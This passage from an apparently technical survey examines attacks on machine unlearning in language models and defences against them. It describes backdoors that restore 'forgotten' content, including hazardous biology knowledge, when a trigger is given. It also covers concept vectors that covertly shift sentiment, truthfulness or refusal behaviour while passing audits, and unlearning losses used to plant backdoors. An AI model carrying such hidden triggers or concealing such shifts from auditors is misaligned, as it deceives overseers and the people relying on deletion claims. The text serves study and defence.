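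The literature does not always make this distinction. Li and colleagues list *Forgetting to Forget* among studies in which unlearning requests activate or implant backdoors, although the attacker in that paper never files a request.

### A model that forgets until it sees the trigger

*Forgetting to Forget*, by Shang, Chen and colleagues, describes an attacker who updates an open-weight model, claims to have complied with deletion requests, and releases the result. The model behaves as if it had forgotten the requested content unless a trigger is present, in which case it produces that content again. The backdoor restores old knowledge instead of adding a new behaviour, and it harms people who asked for a deletion or who rely on a claim that hazardous knowledge is gone.

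The attacker makes one change to the usual unlearning objective. They copy some of the forget examples, add the trigger to the copies, and include these copies $D_p$ among the examples to retain:

$$\min_\theta \; L_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta; D_r \cup D_p).$$

The forget loss suppresses the content, while the retain loss preserves it wherever the trigger appears. The two losses conflict because an example and its triggered copy are nearly identical. To conceal the backdoor, the attacker adds a term that keeps certain internal signals close to those of an honestly unlearned model when the trigger is absent, and to those of the original model when it is present.

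Shang and colleagues tested the attack with negative preference optimization (NPO) and representation misdirection (RMU) on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning books and news articles. The original models had 7 billion parameters and had learned either the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC articles. The knowledge score measures how well a model answers questions about the text, and the verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuations of passages match the original. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

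| Text | Model | Knowledge, no trigger | Knowledge, trigger | Verbatim, no trigger | Verbatim, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Original | 45.83 | 46.28 | 99.70 | 99.70 |
| Books | Honest NPO | 23.93 | 23.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Books | Backdoored NPO | 24.42 | 55.52 | 0.02 | 90.71 |
| Books | Honest RMU | 18.70 | 18.70 | 6.19 | 6.21 |
| Books | Backdoored RMU | 27.48 | 44.83 | 10.87 | 67.33 |
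| News | Original | 63.70 | 63.70 | 56.25 | 56.23 |
| News | Honest NPO | 56.58 | 56.58 | 25.27 | 25.57 |
| News | Backdoored NPO | 51.76 | 58.94 | 0.82 | 40.69 |
| News | Honest RMU | 54.57 | 54.57 | 34.06 | 34.12 |
| News | Backdoored RMU | 42.07 | 43.72 | 22.65 | 33.60 |

The most striking result was for NPO on the books. Without the trigger, the backdoored model scored within half a point of the honest one on both measures. With the trigger, it recited the books almost as well as the original model and answered questions about them better than the original, which Shang and colleagues don't explain. On questions about retained material, it scored 60.47, compared with 62.59 for the honest model. The concealment term contributed to this result. When that term was removed, the knowledge score was 29.03 without the trigger, and the verbatim score was only 70.60 with it.

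Backdoored RMU is easier to detect in the tests on books, where its knowledge score without the trigger is almost 9 points higher than honest RMU's. But a customer who receives only the finished model has no honestly unlearned model to compare it with.

The attack was much weaker on the news articles. Even with the trigger, the backdoored RMU model scored below the honest RMU model on both measures, so the trigger recovered nothing that honest unlearning had removed. The backdoored NPO model recovered some text, with a verbatim score of 40.69 against 25.57 for honest NPO, but its knowledge score was only about 2 points higher. Honest unlearning had left most of the knowledge of these articles in place anyway.

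An inspector may not be able to spot the backdoor by reading the answers either. When asked which class Professor McGonagall taught, the NPO model without a backdoor produced a row of commas. The backdoored model answered "Gryffindor", which is wrong but looks more like a normal model's output. With the trigger, it correctly answered "Transfiguration".

### Recovering hazardous knowledge

Shang and colleagues also tested the attack on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge released with RMU. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25 per cent accuracy. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions and on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects.

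| Model | Version | Biology, no trigger | Biology, trigger | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 67.1 | 65.6 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Honest RMU | 30.5 | 31.6 | 57.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Backdoored RMU | 31.6 | 58.1 | 54.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | Honest NPO | 22.8 | 26.5 | 48.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | Backdoored NPO | 29.1 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Original | 80.5 | 80.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Honest RMU | 29.4 | 30.2 | 76.2 |
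| Qwen-2.5-14B | Backdoored RMU | 34.6 | 69.8 | 73.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Honest NPO | 39.4 | 40.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Backdoored NPO | 42.4 | 62.7 | 69.8 |

With RMU, the trigger restored about four-fifths of each original model's advantage over guessing. With NPO, it restored about a third on Zephyr and two-thirds on the larger Qwen model. The backdoor also lowered MMLU scores by 2 to 3.5 points compared with honest unlearning, a drop that most buyers would probably attribute to unlearning itself.

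The cybersecurity results are weaker. Zephyr's score before unlearning was also lower, at 40.7 per cent. The trigger raised the backdoored RMU model's score from 29.7 to 37.9 per cent, but adding the same phrase to the questions also raised the score of the RMU model without a backdoor, from 27.9 to 31.6. The backdoored NPO model scored 31.9 per cent with the trigger, compared with 29.4 for the NPO model without a backdoor, a gap that could be due to chance.

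### Why the trigger has to come first

A language model processes each word piece by drawing on earlier ones, in proportions called attention weights. Many models give the first few pieces a large share of attention even when those pieces mean little. Shang and colleagues argue that the backdoor works through these positions, which researchers call attention sinks.

In the tests on books, the trigger restored verbatim recall only when it came at the start of the prompt. In the middle or at the end, it left the verbatim score below 2. Putting three irrelevant word pieces in front of the trigger reduced the score from 90.71 to 1.41, but slightly rewording the trigger left it at about 89. With ordinary backdoor training, which fine-tuned a model on triggered examples without any unlearning, the trigger worked about equally well in all three positions.

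They tested the explanation directly by blocking attention to the first eight word pieces while the backdoored NPO model ran, without changing its weights. With the trigger in the prompt, the verbatim score fell from 90.71 to 0.14 and the knowledge score from 55.52 to 40.77. The score on retained material fell only slightly, from 60.47 to 58.02.

This shows that the recovery depends on those positions, but the trigger is in the same positions. A model that cannot attend to a trigger cannot respond to it, whether or not attention sinks play a special part. The test also lacks a control, since Shang and colleagues do not report how well the original model recites the books under the same block. When the trigger was absent, blocking attention weakened the unlearning a little, raising the knowledge score from 24.42 to 32.85.

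A service that inserts its own instructions ahead of the user's text would move this kind of trigger out of position. This protection is weak because anyone who downloads an open model controls the whole prompt, and an attacker who expects standard instructions could account for them in training. Shang and colleagues tested only text triggers in fixed positions, on open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters.

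They recommend that people who release unlearned models state whether they tested for recovery under triggers and report results for several triggers. A dishonest distributor could leave out the trigger it planted, so the advice is most useful when an independent party runs the tests.

### Replacing a random target with a meaningful one

An operator can also bias a model without a trigger. Whoever runs RMU chooses its target vector, which is normally random. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a vector that represents a concept, such as positive sentiment. They present their work as a study of side effects, not as an attack, but warn that the same methods could weaken a model's safety behaviour or make it less truthful.

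Language models appear to represent some concepts as directions in their activations. To find the direction for positive sentiment, Dang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to separate the model's activations on positive and negative sentences. The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, give the concept vector $v$. In place of RMU's random target $c\,u$, the model's activations on a forget text $x$ then move towards

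$$h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + c\,v,$$

where $h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's activation and $c$ sets the size of the shift. This method, which they call representational addition, strengthens the concept. A second method, representational ablation, removes it by moving the activations towards

$$h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) - c\,\langle h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x), v\rangle\, v .$$

The forget text came from the biology and cybersecurity material in WMDP, and the retain text came from Wikipedia. The operator could change how the model judged film reviews without including any in either set.

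### Shifts in sentiment

Dang and colleagues tested sentiment classification by asking the model to label film-review sentences from SST-2 as positive or negative. Zephyr-7B labelled 16.8 per cent of the negative reviews as positive after unlearning with a random vector, and 44.9 per cent after unlearning with the concept vector. Its scores were almost the same in the two runs on both WMDP (25.4 and 26.5 per cent) and MMLU (55.8 and 54.8). An auditor who looked only at those two tests would have little reason to suspect the model trained with the concept vector.

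The table gives the results for addition as percentages. The last two columns show the scores with the random vector first and the concept vector second.

| What the model did | Model | Original | Random vector | Concept vector | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called negative reviews positive | Zephyr-7B | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 | 55.8 / 54.8 | 25.4 / 26.5 |
| Called negative reviews positive | Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 5.6 | 32.5 | 55.9 / 54.5 | 25.5 / 25.8 |
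| Called positive reviews negative | Zephyr-7B | 4.3 | 1.8 | 26.5 | 52.7 / 52.0 | 25.1 / 24.6 |
| Called positive reviews negative | Mistral-7B | 10.2 | 0.7 | 62.8 | 51.3 / 51.2 | 25.3 / 26.7 |
| Refused harmless instructions | Zephyr-7B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 | 54.9 / 51.7 | 26.0 / 26.7 |
| Refused harmless instructions | Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 62.7 / 62.5 | 34.0 / 31.8 |
| Chose the true answer | Zephyr-7B | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 | 55.9 / 54.9 | 25.6 / 28.2 |
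| Chose the true answer | Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 | 53.6 / 53.0 | 25.5 / 25.0 |

The sentiment shift applies to film reviews in general, so a sentiment test would easily find it. After unlearning pushed Zephyr towards positive sentiment, it labelled only 43.9 per cent of the negative reviews correctly and gave neither label for another 11.2 per cent. An attacker might want to limit the bias to one company or product, but none of these experiments does this.

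Random vectors can also seriously damage the model. In one Mistral run with a random vector, the model gave neither the positive nor the negative label for 93.2 per cent of the positive reviews, so it called very few of them negative. The concept vector's effect therefore looks larger when compared with that run than with the original model.

### Truthfulness, stereotypes and refusals

Dang and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw answers based on common misconceptions. The table reports the version in which the model must pick the single true answer. Adding the concept raised accuracy by about 6 points on both models. Ablating it, which is closer to what an attacker would want, lowered accuracy from 39.0 to 26.1 per cent on Zephyr and from 28.2 to 24.1 per cent on Mistral. But the unlearning itself also worked less well on Zephyr after ablation,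 which reduced the model's MMLU score to 52.0 and left its WMDP score at 32.9.

These truthfulness results may overstate the effect on new questions. Dang and colleagues built the vector from half of TruthfulQA's open-ended questions. The multiple-choice test draws on the same questions, and the researchers do not say whether they excluded that half.

The stereotype tests used StereoSet, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence with a stereotyped word, a word that contradicts the stereotype, or an unrelated one. The model's choice is the option it gives the highest probability. The main results concern attempts to reduce stereotyping. On Zephyr, addition lowered the share of stereotyped choices from 52.7 to 47.7 per cent, while a random vector left it at 53.0. On Mistral, addition lowered the share from 60.8 to 36.6 per cent, but a random vector alone lowered it to 46.8.

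Ablation also reduced stereotyped choices, partly by making the model choose unrelated words more often (21.0 per cent of the time on Mistral, up from 7.8). These results are evidence that the choice of vector can influence a model's stereotypes, but not that an operator could reliably increase prejudice against a chosen group.

The effects on refusal were larger. After unlearning with a refusal vector, Llama-3-8B refused every harmless instruction in the test, although its MMLU score stayed within 0.2 points of its score with a random vector. Unlearning with ablation reduced Llama's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 98.1 to 1.9 per cent, and Zephyr's from 90.3 to 49.0 per cent.

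Removing refusals was harder to hide than adding them. Llama's MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 55.1, and its WMDP score fell only from 58.7 to 38.4. An auditor might reject such a model for poor unlearning without noticing that it no longer refused.

The refusal measure is also crude. Dang and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a short list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". The list omits "I cannot", so a model that reworded its refusals would appear to have stopped refusing. Gibberish would also count as a non-refusal. The score therefore doesn't measure how often the model gave useful help with a harmful request.

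The method can also change the language a model writes in. After unlearning with a vector for Vietnamese, Zephyr wrote at least some Vietnamese in 62 per cent of its continuations of English text, up from none. Anyone testing the model would notice that at once, but they could mistake a shift in sentiment or truthfulness for ordinary error.

### How much of this applies to standard RMU

Most of these results come from addition and ablation, which keep the original activation and change it along one direction. Standard RMU discards the original activation and moves everything towards the target vector. When Dang and colleagues replaced standard RMU's random vector with their truth vector, Zephyr's accuracy in choosing the true answer rose from 37.4 to 39.5 per cent, and Mistral's rose from 29.8 to 31.2 per cent. These effects are much smaller than those of addition, and the comparison covers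 only truthfulness, so it is uncertain whether swapping the vector in standard RMU would shift sentiment or refusals as strongly.

An honest operator who draws the vector at random is unlikely to hit a particular concept by accident. If $u$ is equally likely to point in any direction in $d$ dimensions, Dang and colleagues prove that

$$P\big(|\langle u, v\rangle| > \epsilon\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

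for any $\epsilon$ large enough to make the bound informative. Zephyr's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so the chance that a random vector's cosine with a given concept vector exceeds 0.05 in either direction is at most about 1.2 per cent.

The usual RMU recipe doesn't meet this proof's condition, however. It draws every entry of the vector from between 0 and 1, so all the entries are positive and any two vectors have a cosine of about 0.75. A concept that lay along their shared direction would be affected in almost every run. In these tests, standard RMU with a random vector changed truthfulness only slightly, which is reassuring for truthfulness but doesn't cover other concepts.

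Dang and colleagues also added the concept vectors to the unmodified model's activations while it ran. This changed truthfulness too, but it did not selectively remove the hazardous knowledge. Training with the vector does both and stores the bias in the weights, so a recipient who inspects the accompanying software will find no steering code. Dang and colleagues recommend that operators document the forget set, retain set and target concept, and have them reviewed before deployment.

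### Unlearning as a tool for backdoor training

An attacker can also use an unlearning loss without claiming to remove anything. *Forget the Unneeded* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who downloads a tuned model, plants a backdoor and uploads the result as a competitive model for some task. The attack, BCU, uses prompt tuning, which keeps the language model frozen and trains only a small set of numbers that accompany each input. It needs no removal request or forget set from outside.

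Ordinary backdoor training works poorly with very few examples, because the model may link the attacker's output to harmless words that appear beside the trigger. BCU adds a loss that pushes the model's output on triggered text away from the original model's output, with a limit that prevents the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent. Another loss keeps the model's output on clean text close to the original model's. A contrastive term also separates clean from triggered text in the model's internal activations.

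An attack using 15 clean examples and a poisoned copy of each succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time on six text-classification datasets, for both GPT-2-XL and GPT-J-6B. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by no more than 0.3 points. The attack also worked on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B, though clean accuracy on one dataset fell by 1.2 points. In all these tests the model chose among a few labels, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors in longer, free-form answers.

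It is unclear how much the unlearning loss itself contributes. On one GPT-J test, basic backdoor training succeeded 77 per cent of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 5.2 points. Adding the unlearning loss together with the loss on clean text raised the success rate to 89 per cent and reduced the drop in accuracy to 0.5 points. The contrastive part alone succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Yang and colleagues did not test the unlearning loss separately from the loss on clean text. The loss on clean text resembles an ordinary retain loss and could account for much of the smaller drop in accuracy.

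## Screening a request before it runs

A provider can screen a removal request before changing any weights. Screening can stop some malicious requesters, but it doesn't protect against a contractor or distributor who runs the unlearning. The table lists five checks in the order a provider would normally run them.

| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the text in the training data, and does it belong to the requester? | Invented text and other people's records | Genuine records chosen to do harm, including camouflage samples |
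| Does the text match the stored original? | Altered records | Genuine records chosen to do harm |
| Is the wording unusual or repetitive? | Inserted strings and padding | Text that reads normally |
| Which unrelated behaviours would the update change? | Large shifts on subjects the provider tests | Responses to a trigger the provider doesn't know |
| How much have this requester and any linked requesters already changed? | Attacks that need many records | Attacks that need only a few |

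### Confirming the source and the owner

Unlearning methods assume that the forget set is part of the training set. Huang and colleagues tested what happens to an image classifier when nobody checks this. They built some malicious forget sets from photographs in a different collection and others from random pixels. Unlearning ten images lowered accuracy on the retain set by 31 points for the photographs and 67 points for the random pixels. The researchers expect that comparing the images with the training data would detect both kinds.

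For text, a provider can store a hash of each training document, which is a short code computed from its contents, and compare it with the hash of the submitted text. Hashes take up little space, but changing a single comma produces a different code. Many honest requesters would fail this exact test because they copied a newer version of a page or lost its formatting. A more tolerant test splits the submitted text into short overlapping runs of words and measures how many appear in the training data, but greater tolerance also gives an attacker more room to alter the text.

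Ownership of the data in a request is often hard to establish. *From Anchors to Supervision* warns that a requester may submit other users' data, making the model forget something the requester had no right to remove. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer records knows who supplied each record, but a provider that trains on web pages usually doesn't know who supplied their content.

### Comparing the request with the stored original

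Huang and colleagues tested six ways to detect altered images. Four use image hashes (average, perceptual, difference and wavelet hashing), which give similar codes to similar images. The fifth, LPIPS, compares images by their activations in a neural network, and the sixth measures the distance between pixel values. Each scheme rejects a submitted image if it is too far from every stored image.

The test used 100 images from CIFAR-10. To represent honest requesters, the researchers saved the original images as JPEG files at various quality settings, which slightly changes the pixels. They scored each scheme by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the scheme rates a randomly chosen malicious image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so a perfect scheme scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

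Most schemes scored above 0.7 when the attacker could alter the images freely, but scores often fell well below 0.5 when the attacker kept the alterations small, which weakened the attack only slightly. LPIPS went from highly effective to the worst of the six. The malicious images were now closer to the originals than the honest JPEG copies were, so any threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject most honest requests. Rejecting the closest images instead would not help, because the provider would then reject perfect copies first.

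A provider can keep an attacker's alterations from reaching the model by using the submission only to find the matching record, then unlearning its own stored copy. Huang and colleagues propose this for images, and it should work at least as well for text. In the altered-text attack by Chen and colleagues, the requester appends the same short string to every record, and the stored copies don't contain that string. They also wouldn't contain the common words that Ren and colleagues added to their forget text.

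To match a request to a training record, the provider has to keep the full training data. It must also check who owns the record it retrieves, since the closest match may belong to somebody else. An attacker can still choose which genuine records to withdraw. In the image tests with gradient ascent (GA), the worst random choice of ten did far more damage than the average one. Huang and colleagues also tried 500 random selections at each forget-set size with exact unlearning, and the risk rose slightly as the forget set grew.

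### Looking for unusual wording

A provider with no stored copy has to examine the submitted text itself. It can, for example, measure how improbable each token is under the model. Strings produced by a gradient search, such as the one Chen and colleagues append, often look like gibberish and score as highly improbable. Chen and colleagues do not report whether a filter would catch their string.

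An average over the whole record can hide a short insertion. If a record has 400 word pieces with an average negative log-likelihood of 3, and an attacker replaces ten of them with pieces that score 10, the average rises only to about 3.2, which is well within normal variation. A filter that scores ten pieces at a time would find one stretch at 10. The provider should also compare the records within a request, because the same odd string in every record is more suspicious than one odd string.

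Such a filter would probably miss the attack by Ren and colleagues, since each added word is common and harmless. To catch it, the provider would need to compare how often words appear in the request with how often they appear in similar text. Legitimate requests can also look unusual. A model may assign low probability to lists of addresses, computer code and text in less common languages, and a customer's emails may all end with the same signature. A high score is therefore a reason for a person to read the request, but not enough to reject it.

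### Checking how well the model fits the requested records

Camouflage samples read normally and were in the training data, but the model may have learned them poorly because the poison samples taught it conflicting behaviour. Zhang, Tan and colleagues based two defences against their own attack, BAU, on this conflict. Both defences use only the model's output on the records in the unlearning request, so they take little compute.

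The first defence measures the model's uncertainty. If $P(x)_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for image $x$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Impurity}(x) = 1 - \sum_c P(x)_c^2 .$$

The score is about 0.04 when the model gives one class a probability of 98 per cent, and 0.5 when it splits the probability evenly between two classes. The provider flags records with high scores.

The second defence is for SISA and measures how much the probability of the correct label varies across its separate models. A model trained on a camouflage image may classify it confidently while the others do not, whereas ordinary images should get similar scores from all of them.

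The table gives the AUROC for telling camouflage images from clean training images before any removal, for the single-image and trigger versions of BAU.

| Defence | Attack | Models | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | One image | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uncertainty | One image | 5 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Uncertainty | Trigger | 1 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
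| Uncertainty | Trigger | 5 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Disagreement | Trigger | 5 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Disagreement | Trigger | 9 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Zhang, Tan and colleagues do not report detection rates at a fixed threshold, and a test with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. A test with an AUROC of 0.84 might catch three-quarters of malicious records while flagging a quarter of honest ones. If 20 of 2,000 records submitted for deletion were malicious, this test would catch 15 and wrongly flag 495 honest ones. The real error rate could be higher, because the researchers drew their clean images at random, and people who ask for deletion may have unusual records that a model fits poorly.

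Repeating the uncertainty check for each batch of requests improves the chance of detecting an attack. With a single model and the trigger attack, the average AUROC across the four datasets rose from 0.84 before any camouflage was removed to 0.89 after 60 per cent had been removed. The trigger's average success rate was only 18 per cent at that point, so a provider could still have stopped the attack before it became reliable.

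Scanning the model for a backdoor before the first request is much less useful. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tried two existing detectors on models whose camouflage was still in place. One gave an average anomaly score of 1.06 (a score above 2 indicates a backdoor), and the other had an average AUROC of 0.47.

All these results come from image classifiers. A language model's uncertainty depends heavily on the kind of text, so a provider would have to compare each record with similar ones. The disagreement test also requires several models trained on different parts of the data, which few language-model providers have.

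### Predicting what else the update would change

The provider can predict side effects better than most attackers because it has the weights and knows its own unlearning loss and retain set. It can prepare test prompts on unrelated subjects, each with a correct answer and a harmful one. It can then take the inner product of the forget-set gradient with the gradient for each prompt-answer pair to predict whether the update would make that answer more likely.

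Calculating a separate gradient for each of thousands of pairs takes a lot of compute. The provider can get nearly the same information by running the test prompts before and after one small trial step on a private copy of the model. It can then compare the changes with those from earlier honest requests of a similar size, and review any request that causes an unusually large change in the model's outputs on an unrelated subject.

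This could work well against the attack by Chen and colleagues, because a provider that tests a broad set of reviews with false verdicts would look for the same effect as the attacker's gradient search. However, the provider wouldn't know which 20 reviews the attacker had chosen, and a narrow attack might barely affect the others. A hidden trigger is even harder to detect, because the provider can't put an unknown phrase in its test prompts. The forecast also covers only the first step, and a longer run may behave differently.

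Some honest requests would fail this check too. Kim and colleagues found that trying to unlearn personal details the model had never learned disturbed its other knowledge more than unlearning memorised ones did. If a request fails for this reason, the provider could remove those details from the forget set and run the check again.

When a request consists of names, the detection step in SAUP, the defence proposed by Li and colleagues, checks the names for overlap with a list of protected subjects.

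### Limiting one requester and linking related requests

Limiting the number of records per request helps against attacks that need many deletions, such as the one by Chen and colleagues. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, ten altered images were enough to ruin the classifiers, so the provider should also limit how much a request can change the model's weights.

It can do this by shortening any gradient that is too large. If $g_A$ is the gradient from one requester's records and $C$ is the maximum length the provider allows, it uses

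$$\bar g_A = g_A \,\min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_A\|}\right).$$

The inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the predicted effect of one step on any target $T$ is at most $\eta\, C\, \|g_T\|$. This limit holds even for a trigger the provider has never heard of. However, it applies per step and per requester, so an attacker with ten accounts can have up to ten times the effect. It also slows down honest removals, which may need more steps to complete.

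Limiting the number of requests makes it harder to develop an attack by trial and error. Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not see the model's weights and could only measure its loss after unlearning each candidate forget set. In one configuration this search ran for 1,000 steps, each needing at least two trial unlearning runs. Submitting 2,000 trial requests to a real service would attract attention. But an attacker with a similar model can run the trials privately, and keeping the unlearning method secret gives little protection, because images designed for one of three GA variants still lowered accuracy by as much as 91 to 94 points when the provider used another.

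An attacker can split a request over months or between accounts, so the provider needs a running total for each requester and a way to find related requests. It may be able to connect accounts through shared payment details, similar wording, or a rare phrase that recurs in records different people want to withdraw.

The provider should also check the records that would remain after a deletion. In the earlier kettle example, searching the remaining reviews for "kettle" would find the poison before the deletion exposes it. This works when a trigger phrase stands out in the withdrawn text, but probably not for the nearly invisible patterns used in some image attacks, or for clean camouflage requests, where the records to be deleted don't contain the trigger.

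### Accepting only a name

In *From Anchors to Supervision*, the requester submits only a name, with an optional short description if the name is ambiguous, and the provider generates the forget set by questioning its own model. Requesters also don't have to send in the sensitive text they want removed.

The paper's method, MAGE, first asks the model about the named person ten times and records the people, works and places in its answers. Each item $v$ gets a score equal to the share of the $N$ answers that mention it:

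$$s(v) = \frac{\text{number of answers that mention } v}{N}.$$

The model has probably memorised items that recur often enough, and MAGE queries the model about them next to find further connections. MAGE then turns the strongest connections into questions whose answer is the person's name, and makes the model unlearn only those answers. It also generates questions about related people that the model should still be able to answer.

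The paper tested MAGE on Llama-2-7b-chat with RWKU, a benchmark on forgetting famous people. It compared MAGE with ELUDe, which uses Wikipedia and a larger language model to write the forget set, and DirectQA, which asks the model to write questions and answers about the person. The first two score columns show how much of the correct answers the model still reproduced. TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

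| Unlearning method | Source of the forget set | Named person | Related subjects | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| GA | ELUDe | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| GA | DirectQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| GA | MAGE | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| NPO | ELUDe | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| NPO | DirectQA | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| NPO | MAGE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

MAGE used no outside text and removed slightly more than ELUDe, so a provider can build a usable forget set by itself. The paper says that MAGE preserves the model's overall utility, but this is hard to accept for negative preference optimization (NPO), which cut the TriviaQA score by more than half, even though the MMLU score barely changed (from 0.42 to 0.41). A forget set written by the provider can therefore cause large side effects even without an attacker.

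Private individuals may be harder to remove than celebrities, because the model knows less about them. The fictitious authors in TOFU resemble private individuals more closely than celebrities do. GA reduced the average probability of the original answers from 0.995 to 0.149 with MAGE, and to 0.035 with the benchmark's own forget set. In a check of one profile, MAGE recovered the author's birthplace, birth year, genre, award and books, but missed the author's gender and the parents' jobs.

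Varying the share of factually correct items in the forget set from zero to 100 per cent hardly changed the results on RWKU with GA. This suggests that the update mainly suppresses the person's name as an answer, regardless of the question's content.

A name-only service blocks every attack that depends on invented or altered text. It also prevents requesters from picking out particular records, which blocks most camouflage attacks. Requesters can still supply an optional description, and a misleading one could steer the model's answers towards another subject, so the provider should write or verify the description independently. The paper's main experiments do not test the system against an attacker.

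Proxy attacks remain possible because they need only names. MAGE's questions about related people may not prevent the damage, because MAGE finds those people through the model's answers, which may never mention the proxy attack's target.

Checking the requester's identity would help more. A proxy attack depends on a wide choice of names, and requesters have almost no choice if they can only ask to be forgotten under their own name. The risk is greater where a service also accepts requests about brands, books or other people.

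### The duty to act on lawful requests

The GDPR limits how long a provider can spend on these checks. When a person has a valid claim under Article 17, the provider must erase the data without undue delay. Article 12 gives the provider one month to tell the person what action it has taken. It can take up to two more months if the requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the delay within the first month.

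Article 12 also lets a provider ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity. The provider can refuse a manifestly unfounded or excessive request, or charge a reasonable fee for it, but must be able to prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A test that wrongly flags a quarter of honest records is unlikely to provide that proof. If the provider refuses, it must give its reasons and tell the person how to complain.

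Strict quotas could also conflict with these deadlines. A customer who wants 500 records deleted would wait more than four years under a limit of ten deletions a month. Pooling requests into a monthly update fits the deadlines better and reduces any one requester's influence.

A provider can often respond to a warning by changing how it carries out the removal. It can unlearn its stored copy instead of the submitted text, or delete the records from its training data and block the information in the model's output while someone reviews the weight update. The output filter gives the person some protection during the review, though it may or may not satisfy the law on its own.

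Providers have more freedom to refuse requests that do not concern personal data. Article 17 gives a company no right to have its brand forgotten, and an invented passage about no identifiable person isn't personal data. Refusing such requests, unless copyright or a contract requires the provider to remove the material, would screen out many possible proxies and much invented text without affecting people's right to erasure.

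## Choosing an unlearning method

After a request passes screening, the provider chooses the loss, the retain set and how long to train. Nobody has shown that any of the usual losses withstands a crafted request, but they differ in how much influence they give the requester. Gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO) push the model away from answers in the forget text, though NPO pushes less hard as the model becomes less likely to give those answers. Methods that train the model on a replacement answer are much riskier if the requester writes that answer. In representation misdirection (RMU), the requester can influence which text the update affects, but the provider picks the target representation.

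### NPO as weighted gradient ascent

Let $p$ be the probability that the current model gives to a forget answer, $r$ the probability that the original model gave it, and $b$ the NPO parameter written as $\beta$ in the earlier formulas. Since $-\log\sigma(-t) = \log(1+e^t)$, the NPO loss for one example is

$$L = \frac{2}{b}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{r}\right)^{b}\right).$$

Only $p$ depends on the current weights, and the gradient of $(p/r)^b$ is $b\,(p/r)^b\,\nabla\log p$. The chain rule therefore gives

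$$\nabla L = \frac{2}{b}\cdot\frac{b\,(p/r)^b}{1+(p/r)^b}\,\nabla\log p = \frac{2p^b}{p^b+r^b}\,\nabla\log p .$$

The last factor, $\nabla\log p$, is the GA gradient. The fraction is the weight that Zhang and colleagues derived. This weight starts at 1, where $p = r$, and then falls at a rate that depends heavily on $b$.

| Probability of the forget answer, relative to the original | Weight with $b = 0.1$ | Weight with $b = 1$ |
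|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| One hundredth | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| One millionth | 0.40 | 0.000002 |

Because $p$ here is the probability of the whole answer, the weight also depends on the answer's length. With $b = 0.1$, if every word piece becomes 10 per cent less likely, the weight falls to 0.74 for a 50-piece answer and to 0.01 for a 500-piece one. The same $b$ can therefore slow the forgetting of a long passage almost at once while barely affecting a short answer.

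### What the weight predicts about an attack

The first NPO step is the same as the first GA step, with or without a retain loss, if the other settings match. Forget text prepared against GA by gradient matching therefore matches the first NPO step equally well. After that, each example's gradient has the same direction as under GA but is smaller, as long as the example's answer stays less likely than it was originally.

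The toy sentiment classifier shows how late the brake can act. The table repeats the earlier attack with steps of size 5.

| Measure | GA | NPO, $b = 0.1$ | NPO, $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's probability of "positive" after 1 step | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| After 2 steps | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| After 3 steps | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Weight of "delivery" after 10 steps | 41 | 15 | 3.2 |

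The target's label flips on the first step under all three settings. Negative preference optimization (NPO) prevents much of the later drift, which would ruin a real model, but by then the attacker has already caused the wrong label.

This calculation doesn't prove that a crafted request would implant a behaviour in a language model through NPO. The required change might take many steps, and the weight could fall too far before the change is complete. NPO also weights each example separately. If an attacker has chosen several examples so that their unwanted side effects cancel out, those effects will no longer cancel when the model forgets some examples faster than others. Optimisers such as Adam can partly offset the falling weight, because they rescale steps according to recent gradient sizes.

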